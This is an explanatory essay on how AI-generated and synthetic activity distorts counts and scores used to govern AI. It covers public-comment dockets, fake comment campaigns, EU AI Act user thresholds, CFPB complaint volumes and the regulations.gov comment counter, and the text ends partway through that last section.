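# How AI-generated activity distorts the measurements used to govern AI

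## What the measurements are and how machine activity enters them

*A 50-year-old economics law* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a working paper on more than 100,000 software developers. The paper found that coding agents (AI systems that write and change programs with little supervision) raised the number of lines of code by 741%, while the number of software releases rose by 20%.

A manager who measured progress by lines of code would conclude that output had grown more than eightfold, while one who counted releases would see a rise of a fifth. The line count is an indicator, a recorded number that stands for something else, in this case progress on the product. An indicator is valid to the extent that it supports the conclusion someone draws from it, so the same number can be valid for one purpose and useless for another. The line count, for example, is still a fair guide to how much code someone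 will have to maintain.

Governments, companies and researchers rely partly on such indicators to steer AI. They count comments on proposed rules and users of AI systems, and they rank models by test scores. Each number rests on an assumption about what a single unit, such as one comment or one user, represents. The people who publish the total seldom state that assumption.

| Indicator | What it stands for | Assumption about each unit |
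|---|---|---|
| Comments on a proposed rule | Public concern about the rule | A person or organisation chose to write |
| Survey answers | Opinion in a population | A member of that population answered |
| Registered or active users | How many people a system reaches | One account is one person |
| Citations | Influence of a piece of research | A researcher read the work and used it |
| Votes on a leaderboard, a public ranking of AI models | Which model people prefer | A person compared the answers |
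| Score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule | Ability at that kind of task | The model had not met the answers before |

### What the cost of a unit used to do

Many of these counts relied on an unwritten safeguard, the time it took a person to produce each unit. If a letter to a regulator takes twenty minutes to write, ten thousand letters take more than 3,300 hours, or about two years of full-time work. Anyone who wanted to fake that many had to find people to write them. Someone who gave up an evening to write also probably cared about the rule, so the letter provided information about its writer beyond its contents.

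Economists call such an act a costly signal, and job applications offer good evidence of what happens when the act becomes easier. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the arrival of an AI cover-letter tool on a large online labour platform. They compared the change in letters from workers who received the tool with the change in letters from workers who did not. Access to the tool made letters more closely tailored to the job posts, but the correlation between tailoring and callbacks from employers fell by 52% after the tool arrived. The drop was immediate and larger among experienced employers, and employers began to look at work histories instead.

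Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used data from Freelancer.com to estimate a model of a market in which workers put effort into their applications. They then simulated the market with written applications that reveal nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Because the simulation removes the signal completely, it is a more extreme case than the one Cui and colleagues observed.

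When applications became easy to write, employers could no longer learn about applicants from the effort they had put in. The applicants were still real people, so a platform that only wanted to know how many had applied could still count applications.

When AI makes something easier to produce, counts of it tend to rise. Scientific publishing is an early example. According to *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026), submissions to the publisher Springer Nature grew by more than 30% in 2025, to 3.1 million, and submissions to arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review, grew by 14.3%, from 248,823 to 284,486. Neither figure isolates AI's contribution. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes more direct evidence, an analysis of 6,957 initial submissions to a single journal between 2021 and 2026. Submissions rose by 42% after the release of ChatGPT, and manuscripts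 with high scores for AI assistance made up much of the increase. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (2026) adds that editors were much more likely to reject manuscripts without review if they contained substantial AI-generated text. A rising count of submissions is therefore a poor guide to the amount of publishable research.

AI has also made reviews easier to produce. *AI-Augmented Science and the New Institutional Scarcities* (2026) cites an estimate that AI had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the reviews at recent AI conferences. It also finds that AI-assisted grant proposals converge on the vocabulary and structure that funders reward, whether or not they have the depth to match. Some of the strain on peer review predates these tools. Across six journals in ecology and evolution, the share of invitations to review that led to a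 completed review fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015.

Some institutions have responded by limiting submissions or charging for them. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two submissions per calendar month. The journal *California Management Review* introduced submission fees a month earlier, after finding that its existing caps were not enough. These measures are crude and also burden honest authors, but they show how much the effort of writing a paper used to limit submissions.

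### Synthetic, assisted, contaminated, gamed

Synthetic activity is text, clicks, answers, votes, citations or usage that software produces where the measurement is meant to capture people acting for themselves. AI-assisted activity comes from a person who used AI to help produce it and who stands behind the result. Both terms describe where a unit of activity comes from, not how it affects the measurement. Contamination occurs when units enter a measurement without carrying the information they are assumed to carry, whether or not anyone intended it. Gaming is deliberate action to move an indicator without changing what it stands for.

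A woman who objects to a proposed rule might draft a rough letter and have a chatbot polish it. This AI-assisted activity does not distort a count of objectors, because she holds the objection and sent one letter. But if officials treat fluent prose as a sign that the writer knows the subject, her letter distorts that judgement, because the fluency came from the chatbot.

Now suppose a lobbying firm has software write the letter and send it in the name of a stranger who has never heard of the rule. The letter is synthetic activity, and it contaminates the count. It is also gaming, because the firm wants to raise the count without changing public opinion. Submitting a comment or an answer under the name of someone who did not agree to it is false attribution, which wrongs the named person as well as the people who rely on the count. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance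 Costs* (2026) points to documented cases of this in research, where AI-generated articles were published under the names of real researchers who had not written them.

An AI agent that shops for its owner is harder to classify. Say the owner asks for running shoes, and the agent opens forty product pages and buys one pair. The purchase belongs in the sales figures as AI-assisted activity, because it reflects a real person's demand and the owner takes responsibility for it. But if the shop sells advertising on the assumption that a person looked at each page, the forty page views are synthetic activity for the advertiser, even though nobody meant to deceive the advertiser or the shop.

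A crawler, a program that copies web pages for a search engine or for training an AI model, can end up in the same visitor count. No customer is behind its visit, so if the shop reports it as a visitor, the count contains synthetic activity and is contaminated, again with no gaming.

Whether a unit belongs in a count depends on whether it still shows what it would have shown if a person had produced it unaided. Knowing that a machine took part is not enough to decide this.

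### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The best-known statement about how measurements go wrong comes from Charles Goodhart, a British economist who worked at the Bank of England. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975, he said that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it in order to control something. He recalls the remark in a retrospective note, *Goodhart's law* (2018), which gives a 1984 publication of his as the best place to find it. In *Whither Now?* (1997), he drops the words "tend to" and calls the law a "jocular footnote". The sentence most people quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a 1997 restatement by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

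Goodhart's law was originally about monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks tried to control inflation by steering whichever measure of the money supply had tracked national income most steadily. The relationship then broke down in many countries, and most severely for the measure the central bank had picked. Something similar happened again in Britain after 1979, when the government had a target for a broad measure of money. In the summer of 1980 it lifted a control on bank deposits, and banks brought business they had moved out of the control's reach back onto their books. The target measure jumped by nearly 5% in a month, more than twice what Goodhart and his colleagues had forecast, with no similar surge in national income afterward. Goodhart says the law rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis, so it is best read as a rule of thumb with a good record.

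The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a related conclusion from his work on evaluating social programmes. Campbell (1979) wrote in *Assessing the impact of planned social change* that the more heavily people rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressures to corrupt it become, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Unlike Goodhart's law, Campbell's covers the activity behind the number as well as the number itself. His example was Soviet industry, where a nail factory judged by weight made the largest nails and one judged by quantity made the smallest. He also expected that once communities knew what an opinion survey was for, political organisations would coach people on their answers, and that there would be "efforts comparable to ballot-box stuffing".

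Some companies have tried to get their employees to use more tokens, the units of text, usually a few characters long, that providers use to measure and bill AI use. Lopopolo gives the example of Meta, which had internal token leaderboards, and describes how an engineer can climb such a ranking by running agents in pointless loops or generating documents that no one reads. This can happen even when no one is especially cynical. Lopopolo cites research on what management scholars call surrogation, in which managers first treat a metric as an imperfect stand-in for a goal and later treat it as the goal itself.

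Both laws describe what happens when someone uses a number to control or decide something and people respond to that pressure. Contamination can happen without it. The operator of a crawler may not know that the shop's visitor count exists. A developer who gathers web pages to train a model may pick up a benchmark's questions because somebody discussed them on a forum, and the model's score will rise even though nobody tried to raise it. An indicator that has never been a target can lose its validity merely because software has taken up an activity that only people used to perform. The usual cure for gaming is to remove the reward. Engineers will stop inflating token counts if a manager stops rewarding high ones, but this cure will not stop crawlers from inflating a visitor count, because their visits do not depend on any reward for a high count.

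### How much contamination it takes to change a decision

Let N be the observed count, H the part that people produced and S the synthetic part, so that

N = H + S.

Suppose that a decision follows when the count reaches a threshold T, and that N is at or above T. The human part alone reaches the threshold only if N − S is at least T, which means that S can be no larger than N − T. Dividing by N gives the largest synthetic share that leaves the decision standing:

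decision margin = 1 − T/N.

The decision margin is the share of a count that would have to be synthetic to change the decision based on that count. An official can calculate it from the count and the threshold, without an estimate of S, and use it to work out how accurate a detector would have to be before anyone runs one.

Suppose an agency must hold a public hearing on a proposed rule if it receives at least 10,000 comments, and it receives 12,500. The decision margin is 1 − 10,000/12,500, or 20%. If 1,500 of the comments (12%) are synthetic, the other 11,000 are from people, which is still enough to require the hearing. If the agency had received only 10,200 comments, the margin would have been about 2%, and the same synthetic share would have left 8,976 from people, too few to require a hearing.

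Suppose the agency also reports which side had more comments. Of the 11,000 people, 5,800 oppose the rule and 5,200 support it. If the synthetic comments take sides at random, they add about 750 to each side, and the agency counts roughly 6,550 opposed and 5,950 in support. The opponents still lead by about 600, though chance will typically move that lead by about 40 in either direction. This noise makes the result less precise and, here, pulls the opponents' share slightly towards one half, from 52.7% to 52.4%.

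If all 1,500 synthetic comments support the rule, the agency counts 6,700 comments in favour and 5,800 against, and wrongly reports that more commenters support the rule than oppose it. Without the synthetic comments, only 5,200 are in favour. This error is called bias because it moves the result in one direction. The apparent lead of 900 is 7.2% of the docket, so it is false if synthetic comments supporting the rule make up more than 7.2% of the docket, and here they make up 12%. The same synthetic comments do not change the decision on the hearing, but they make the report on public opinion wrong.

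A larger sample reduces noise but not bias. If every number in the example were ten times as large, the random swings would be smaller relative to the lead, but the one-sided comments would still overturn the result. Synthetic units can only increase a plain total, because S is never negative, so even accidental contamination biases a count upwards. Undercounts occur when someone leaves out real people, for instance because a filter has mistaken them for machines.

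### A legal example: Annex XIII of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, gives counts and scores of this kind a formal role. It places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". General-purpose models can perform a wide range of tasks, as the models behind chatbots do. Under Article 51, a model falls into the stricter class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The European Commission can also place a model in that class if it decides, using the criteria in Annex XIII, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

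The annex has seven points, (a) to (g). Points (a) to (d) cover the number of parameters (the internal values that training adjusts), the quality or size of the training data, the computation used in training, and the model's types of input and output. Fake accounts cannot alter any of these. Point (e) covers benchmarks and other evaluations of capability, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous it is and what tools it can use. Point (f) is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU's internal market. This impact is presumed once the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. Point (g) is the number of registered end-users, for which the annex sets no threshold.

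The threshold in point (f) creates a presumption about market impact but does not classify the model by itself. Under *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, classification should rest on an overall assessment of the criteria. The threshold still has a decision margin, like any other. With 10,500 registered business users, the margin is just under 5%, so about 500 empty or automated accounts would decide whether the presumption applies. With a million, the margin is 99%, and no plausible number of synthetic registrations would change the result. The count is most fragile for models of moderate reach. The classification also depends most on the count for these models, since many of the largest models will cross the computation threshold anyway. Point (g) gives the Commission a number to consider but sets no threshold, so nobody can compute a margin for it in advance.

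The method for counting these users is less settled than the annex suggests. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, an external study for the Commission's research centre, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. They propose that providers report each month how many registered users sent a model more than a set number of requests. They list low noise as an advantage of this metric, assuming that "one user = one person in most cases". That assumption is reasonable for people typing into a chat window but weaker for agents with their own accounts. The minimum number of requests does not filter out such agents, because it excludes people who tried the model once but still counts programs that call it all day. Röttger and colleagues reject public substitutes such as download counts and social media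 mentions, mainly because these are too indirect as measures of actual use and partly because some are easy to game. Their chosen metric, however, depends on figures from providers, and a provider that wants to avoid the extra duties benefits from a low count.

Under *Recital 111*, thresholds and tools for assessing high-impact capabilities, including benchmarks, should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated risk. A benchmark score that rose because the model had already seen the questions predicts less than the same score on unfamiliar ones, but the score alone doesn't show whether the model had seen them.

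Annex XIII has not changed since the Act came into force in August 2024. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, revised Annexes I and VIII and added an Annex XIV, but left Annex XIII and Articles 51 and 52 unchanged. It also made one more power depend on a count of users. The Commission's AI Office now has sole supervision of AI systems built into very large online platforms, which are designated under the Digital Services Act based on their user numbers. Article 52(4) lets the Commission specify and update the Annex XIII criteria without another amending regulation, through a delegated act that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within a set period. The Commission could use that power to define a registered user.

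## Public comments: who stands behind a submission

US federal agencies must make most rules through a procedure called notice and comment. *Tax Regulations* (2026), an audit of tax rulemaking by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the steps. The agency announces the proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and collects comments in a docket, the rule's public file. It then issues a final rule that responds to the comments, and publishes it at least 30 days before it takes effect. Anyone can comment through regulations.gov, even anonymously. The agency must consider every relevant point, but it does not have to change the rule or side with the majority of commenters.

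People count the comments all the same, and campaigners and reporters cite the totals as evidence of what the public thinks.

### Who wrote it, who sent it and who agreed

Someone who calls a comment "fake" may mean that software wrote it, that someone else sent it, or that the person named on it never agreed to it. Any one of these can be true without the others. If a tenants' association drafts a letter opposing a rule, five hundred members sign it, and the association uploads the copies, the members neither wrote nor sent the letters. But they agreed to them, so it is correct to count five hundred objectors. If a lobbyist writes a letter without AI and files it under a name from a marketing list, the letter is no evidence of what that person thinks.

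The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, would call the tenants' letters a mass mail campaign. In 2021 it defined computer-generated comments as those generated by a software algorithm, "replacing both human content generation and human interaction with the agency". If a woman has a chatbot draft her objection, then reads it and sends it herself, her comment falls outside that definition because a human still interacted with the agency.

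Her way of using AI seems to be typical. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) collected 84 recent surges in demand on public services, including courts, complaint offices and consultations, that officials or reputable outside sources had linked to AI. In almost all of them, people used AI to produce text and did the rest themselves. Most of these users were ordinary people acting in good faith, and only a few cases involved organised campaigns to overwhelm an office. The collection cannot show how much of any surge AI caused, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT existed.

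An official counting how many people object to a rule needs to know whether each person named on a letter agreed to it. Who wrote the letter matters only if it also has to serve as evidence of expertise.

### The 2017 net neutrality docket

The largest known case of fake comments predates ChatGPT by five years. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, was preparing to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies more for faster delivery. The docket drew a record 22 million-plus comments. In 2021 the New York Attorney General found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel 2021, Associated Press).

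About 8.5 million of the fake comments came from a campaign for repeal that the broadband industry funded through a nonprofit called Broadband for America. According to the Attorney General, quoted in Common Dreams (2021), the campaign hired lead generators, marketing firms that collect consumers' details, to recruit supporters by offering gift cards and sweepstakes entries. Nearly all of these firms made up the responses instead. Law & Crime reported that they attached the names and personal information of real people who had not agreed. The campaign cost $4.2 million, or about 50 cents per fake comment.

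The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. Three lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million in penalties and surrendered profits. If the companies did not know, the lead generators deceived their own client as well as the FCC. The client wanted supporters but counted sign-ups, which the firms could supply without finding real supporters.

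One 19-year-old college student submitted another 7.7 million comments, and the rest came from unknown sources, according to Government Technology's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?* The student supported net neutrality and used invented names. These comments distorted the count in the same way as those from the industry's contractors, but they were harder to expose by asking the people named on them. The contractors had falsely attributed comments to millions of real people, any of whom could have searched the docket and complained.

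Before generative AI, one student could already submit millions of comments, and a marketing firm could attach names to them for pennies. Generative AI has mainly made it easier to give every comment its own wording.

### The South Coast emails

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted on two rules, nearly two years in the making, that would have set sales targets for electric furnaces and water heaters and added fees to new gas ones, starting at $100 for furnaces and $50 for water heaters. The district expected the rules to cut smog-forming nitrogen oxides by six tons a day and prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. Items on the board's agenda usually attract a handful of comments, but more than 20,000 emails opposed these rules. The board rejected them 7 to 5. It then agreed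 7 to 4 to look at less strict options, according to Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances*.

The Los Angeles Times later used public records to trace the emails to CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Its investigation appears in Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign but did not answer questions about who paid for it. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the Southern California Gas Company, which publicly opposed the rules. CiviClick's chief executive said the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region from its database. If each email came from a different person, about 4% of those contacted responded.

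The district's staff had their own doubts about the emails. One email thanked the executive director for opposing rules that his own staff had written. The cybersecurity team then wrote to 172 of the people named on the emails to ask whether they had sent or authorised them. Of the five who replied, two confirmed their messages and three said they knew nothing about them. A campaigner from the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, reached four more people on the list, who all said they had not sent emails. These figures come from QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), a copy of a Fast Company article.

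CiviClick denies using AI to fabricate messages or sending any email without consent. It says its platform asks people about an issue, such as how a tax increase would affect their budget, and uses AI to turn their answers into a personal email. It also uses AI to predict who is likely to respond to a campaign. The Los Angeles Times could not establish how the company used AI in this case. The district said it had too few replies to draw a firm conclusion, and its executive director spoke of more "aggressive" ways of sampling the senders. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) reports that state legislators have asked for an investigation.

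If CiviClick's account is right, the emails are AI-assisted activity, and the district was correct to read them as messages from some 20,000 people who opposed the rules. If the people who denied writing are typical, most of the emails are false attribution. Reading the emails cannot show which is true, because one that AI composed from a resident's answers could look exactly like one it composed without any resident's input. The denials are good evidence that something went wrong with some of the emails, even allowing for people who clicked through a form and forgot, but there are far too few denials to show what share of the 20,000 was false. The board also faced a federal prosecutor's threat to sue, so the vote is weak evidence of how much the emails mattered.

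Even if CiviClick's account is true, a smaller problem remains. A resident may answer a few questions about her household budget and agree to send an email, but the campaign chose the subject and the software selected the arguments. The district can fairly count her as an opponent, but it would be wrong to treat her email as an independent account of how the rules would affect her.

### Washington State and Ohio

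In February 2026 Washington State's legislature considered an income tax on millionaires. Before a hearing there, people can sign in online to record that they are for or against a bill. Sign-ins are not comments on a rule, but reporters and legislators read the totals in much the same way. More than 100,000 names appeared against the tax before the House hearing and fewer than 10,000 appeared as "pro" or "other", according to KUOW's *Supporters claim fraudulent sign-ins made Washington's proposed millionaire's tax look unpopular*. Victoria Hunt, a state senator who had co-sponsored the bill, told reporters that someone had signed in against it under her name without permission. The Spokesman-Review reported that others, including former Democratic congressman Derek Kilmer, also said they had not signed in.

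Organisers who backed the tax counted 37,824 further opposition sign-ins under repeated names across the House and Senate hearings, with some names entered 50 to 100 times. Some of these sign-ins were for the Senate hearing, but even subtracting all of them from the House figure leaves more than 62,000 against the tax, over six times the number in favour. The opposition would therefore have led without the duplicates. The true number of false sign-ins could be higher, because a search for duplicates misses anyone whose name a stranger used only once. It is also unclear who was responsible. Unmitigated Risk's *The Data Doesn't Support the Narrative* (2026) disputes the claim that the anti-tax side cheated, and notes that the analysis behind it came from a group that supports the tax.

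The evidence that AI took part is weak. Techdirt's *37,000 Fake AI Comments Mysteriously Oppose Washington State's Effort* (2026) mentions AI in its headline, and Wilson's *Legislatures brace for onslaught of AI-generated comments* (2026) describes a campaign that "appears to be" the first to use an AI-backed system. But a sign-in needs only a name and a position, so there is no letter for AI to write, and a simple script can enter the same name a hundred times. Schmitz and colleagues note that on short forms and in fixed fields, a submission made with AI may look identical to any other. Officials mostly notice AI when they have long texts to read.

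Energy projects and green regulations have drawn large volumes of public comments, often with help from automation and AI, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). In Morrow County, Ohio, Open Road Renewables applied to build a 94-megawatt solar farm. One of the company's vice presidents checked the public comments and found at least 34 from people who had apparently given false names or lied about living in the county, WYSU (2026) reported. All 34 opposed the project, including one whose writer claimed to speak for "REAL PEOPLE THAT LIVE HERE".

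The Ohio Power Siting Board refused the permit in March 2026. Kowalski reports in *Ohio blocks big solar farm, despite apparently fake public comments* that the board acknowledged the suspect comments but found substantial opposition without them, including resolutions from local governments. The developer disagreed about residents' views. By its count, nearly half of the comments from nearby towns supported the project after it removed duplicate, anonymous and unverifiable ones. Removing anonymous comments may also remove real opponents who did not want their neighbours to know their names, so a count by the developer is no more neutral than one by the board. Kowalski does not mention AI, and a person could write a two-line comment under an invented name without it.

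### Complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

The main doubt in these disputes is whether the named person agreed to the submission. Consumer complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which forwards them to financial companies, are harder to judge, because a complaint can mislead anyone counting complaints even if a real person agreed to it.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, more than double the 3.2 million of 2024, according to Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026), a law firm's summary of the official report. American Banker's *CFPB complaints skyrocket amid efforts to defund, cut staff* puts the 2023 total at 1,657,600, so complaints nearly quadrupled in two years. About 88% of the 2025 complaints concerned credit reports, which lenders use to judge borrowers.

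Observers disagree about the cause. WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB?* (2026) lists growing awareness of the CFPB and tight household budgets, while the bureau blames credit repair scammers who file duplicate and often fraudulent complaints. American Banker adds a scam that spread on TikTok and quotes a data analyst who says generative AI makes it harder to tell legitimate complaints from fraudulent ones. None of these accounts separates AI's effect from the other causes.

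A woman might find a real error in her credit record and have a chatbot write the complaint. Her AI-assisted complaint is genuine and belongs in the count. But if she would not have written it herself, the count now includes a grievance that would have gone unrecorded in 2023. With many people like her, comparing the total with earlier years is no longer a valid way to tell whether consumers' problems are increasing, although the total better reflects how many consumers have them.

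She might instead pay a credit repair company to file for her. The law allows this. The definition of a consumer that CFPB (2026) cites in its annual report includes "an agent, trustee, or representative acting on behalf of an individual". But if the company files the same complaint five times, the bureau counts five complaints about one person's problem.

A man who wants to escape a genuine debt might buy a template online and falsely tell the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) that someone stole his identity. He is a real person who sent the complaint himself and agrees with all of it, so it is not synthetic activity, but it still inflates a count of consumers whom companies have wronged. He is not gaming the count either, because his aim is to get the debt off his record. Fraudsters can also file complaints in other people's names, which is false attribution. PYMNTS's *Credit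 Reporting Breakdowns Drive CFPB Complaint Wave* reports that in 2025 companies gave administrative responses to about 540,800 complaints, roughly 8% of the total, because fraud, scams or identity theft prevented them from confirming a relationship with the consumer. This figure does not measure false attribution, because it combines several problems and depends on the companies' own judgement.

The 2026 total will not be comparable with these either. In February the bureau added warnings and eligibility statements to its complaint form, and NCLC's *Despite new hurdles, consumers should continue to submit complaints* (2026) argues that these additions make it harder for people to seek help. A fall in complaints could mean that fewer scammers are filing, or that more people with real problems have given up.

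The number of submissions copied from templates can be estimated only because the copies resemble one another. *How Copy-Paste Credit Washers Wrecked The CFPB Database*, a post on the financial crime blog Frank on Fraud, used an AI model to analyse the 3.8 million complaint narratives that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had published by July 2026, and concluded that 43% came from templates. People with real grievances also use templates, so the figure estimates copying, not fraud.

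### When every letter is different

Agencies have long relied on the resemblance between copies of a form letter. Staff who receive ten thousand copies can group them, read one and record the number. ACUS recommends that agencies consider posting a single example of identical comments, or reporting separately how many were identical or nearly so. Readers can then see how many people joined a campaign without mistaking the copies for independent judgements.

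Software can find near-copies as well as exact ones. A common method breaks each letter into overlapping runs of, say, five words and compares the runs:

similarity = runs found in both letters ÷ runs found in either letter.

A 200-word form letter contains 196 runs of five consecutive words. If a supporter adds a 20-word sentence at the end, her version contains 216 runs, including all 196 from the original. The similarity is 196/216, or 91%, and the software puts the two letters in the same group.

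Suppose two supporters ask a chatbot to object to a fee on behalf of tenants. One letter contains the sentence "The fee will raise costs for families who rent", and the other "Renters like me would end up paying more". The sentences make the same point but share no words. If the rest of the letters differ as much, their similarity is zero, and the software treats them as unrelated. This can happen even if the supporters don't intend to deceive anyone, because the chatbot words its answers differently each time.

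Officials at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, described this problem to GAO. A 2023 proposal on reporting digital-asset transactions, such as sales of cryptocurrency, has 44,821 comments on regulations.gov. Some commenters disclosed that they had used AI, and others complained that people had "spammed" the agency with AI-written submissions. The officials noted that AI words the same point differently for each person, and GAO concluded that this makes near-duplicates harder to identify. The IRS has no way to recognise comments written with AI, and its officials say they must consider and address every unique comment, whether or not AI generated it.

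The old method still partly worked. The IRS ran the digital-asset comments through litigation software with no AI features, and GAO found that this helped identify duplicates. Officials also said that they had enough staff at the time and that the volume did not substantially delay the rule. A 2023 proposal on a tax credit for clean hydrogen drew 29,989 comments, and officials attributed the mass comments to interest groups that had given their members templates. Such letters are still easy to group, but grouping becomes harder as organisers switch to tools that reword the letter for each sender.

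Individual wording also took effort to produce, so it distinguished people who wrote their own letters from those who signed a form. Chatbots reduce that effort, which makes individual wording a weaker signal, as happened with tailored cover letters.

Newer software can compare meaning instead of wording, and would probably group the two sentences about rent. It would also group comments from two strangers who had each worried about their rent without hearing from any campaign. Shared meaning is weaker evidence of a common source than shared wording, because people who write separately often object to a rule for the same reason but almost never choose the same 200 words. An agency that groups comments by meaning can report how many make each argument, but it cannot tell from the text how many people thought of the argument independently.

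## Public comments: whether the number of submissions affects decisions

A federal agency can write a sound rule without knowing how many people its comments represent, because the Administrative Procedure Act, the US law that governs notice and comment, does not require agencies to consider the number of comments. Marcum and Paine, who both used to read and answer public comments in federal jobs, point this out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026). An agency must address a single letter that finds an error in its cost estimate, but it can use one paragraph to answer ten thousand letters that merely object to the cost.

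In McKenzie's *Senate Passes Stopgap Funding Bill Blocking OMB Grantmaking Rule* (2026), Stuart Shapiro, a dean at Rutgers University, says the comment process is "not a vote". But if an agency poorly explains why it rejected commenters' suggested changes, a court can find the rule arbitrary or capricious and order a revision.

The best reason not to panic about synthetic comments is that a million copies of an argument an agency has already answered give it no new reason to change the rule, though they take up staff time.

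Research on past rules mostly supports this view. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (Balla et al., 2022), a study based on a report for ACUS, concluded that such comments were not a crisis for regulation. Balla and colleagues knew of no evidence of widespread harm to particular rules or to the system as a whole. However, they wrote before ChatGPT's release, and a lack of known harm is weaker evidence than a measurement would be.

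Evidence on whether the number of comments affects agencies' decisions is mixed. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews several attempts to measure the influence of comments. One found that mass campaigns had little measurable effect on final rules. In another, 115 former Environmental Protection Agency regulators said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. But work by the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee and others found that agencies respond to the number of comments as well as their content, and that businesses have disproportionate influence.

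An agency can acknowledge a comment without acting on it. Prasad, in *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns*, compared how the EPA treated 720 mass campaigns and 417 comments from companies and organisations. The agency acknowledged 81% of the campaigns and 79% of the organisations' comments, but it cited the organisations' comments individually more often. Alexander Love's later study of 854 federal rules, which Tran and colleagues also describe, found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies cite comments partly to build a record they can defend in court.

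The law professor Nina Mendelson has long argued that agencies should take mass comments more seriously as expressions of what the public wants, most recently in an essay that the Center for Progressive Reform reprinted. Someone who will lose a benefit under a new rule may have a strong preference but no technical argument. Following Mendelson's advice would give these people more influence, but it would also give more influence to anyone who could fake comments from them.

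### Who does respond to totals

The legal argument applies only to federal agencies writing rules, but other people also see the total number of comments. Elected and appointed boards can weigh public opposition however they like, as the South Coast air district's board could when it received more than 20,000 disputed emails. Legislators can too, and reporters often treat a large number of comments as news in itself.

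Very large dockets are still rare enough to attract attention. Marcum and Paine found that few rules on regulations.gov reach 100,000 published comments, although the average yearly total across all rules rose from about 279,000 in 2008–2015 to 1.52 million in 2016–2025. A few dockets with organised campaigns account for much of the volume. The growth began long before chatbots, so it does not measure their effect.

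In May 2026 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed a rule that would give political appointees the final say over which research grants the government funds. When the comment period closed on 13 July, the counter on regulations.gov showed 496,769 comments received. Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026) reported that figure as the number of comments sent in. The Environmental Protection Network's *Nearly 500,000 Comments Submitted in Response to Trump Administration's Proposal* (2026) said the public had submitted them and their volume showed widespread concern. The American Association for the Advancement of Science also read the volume as a sign of researchers' deep concern, according to McKenzie's *Proposed Grantmaking Reforms Prompt Huge, Negative Response* (2026). *What a Comment Period Can't Count*, from the advocacy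 newsletter Climate Reserve, went furthest, calling a comment period "an unusually literal measurement instrument" that counts people one comment at a time.

On 7 August Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, told colleagues that the proposed grantmaking rule had drawn "nearly 500,000 comments" and that she could not remember another proposed rule drawing so many negative ones. Early the next morning the Senate voted 90–6 for a short-term spending bill that blocked the rule until 11 December. The House passed the bill on 1 September, according to the Rutgers Bloustein School's *Congress Delays OMB Grantmaking Rule with Stopgap Funding Bill* (2026).

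The episode shows that a senior legislator thought the total would persuade other senators, but it doesn't establish that the number blocked the rule. Collins had asked OMB to withdraw several sections on 6 July, and three days later the count was still about 98,900, according to Eos' *Proposed OMB Rule Change Approaches 100,000 Public Comments*. Senate Democrats had called for a complete withdrawal, and the bill also kept the government open, which gave senators another reason to vote for it.

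### The regulations.gov counter

The total was probably about three times too high, and the most likely cause is a field on the regulations.gov comment form. Anyone who attached a file to a comment had to say whether it contained comments from more than one person or organisation. Those who answered yes then entered how many persons or entities the file represented, and the form accepted any number from 1 to 999,999. The website added that number to the docket's count of comments received.

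Haddad and Marcum (2026), in *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg*, tested the comment counter on a notice about wilderness from the US Bureau of Land Management. On the morning of 16 July the notice had 310 comments. They submitted one comment with an attachment and entered 999,999 in the box for the number of comments. The next day the counter showed more than a million comments, of which the agency had posted 301.

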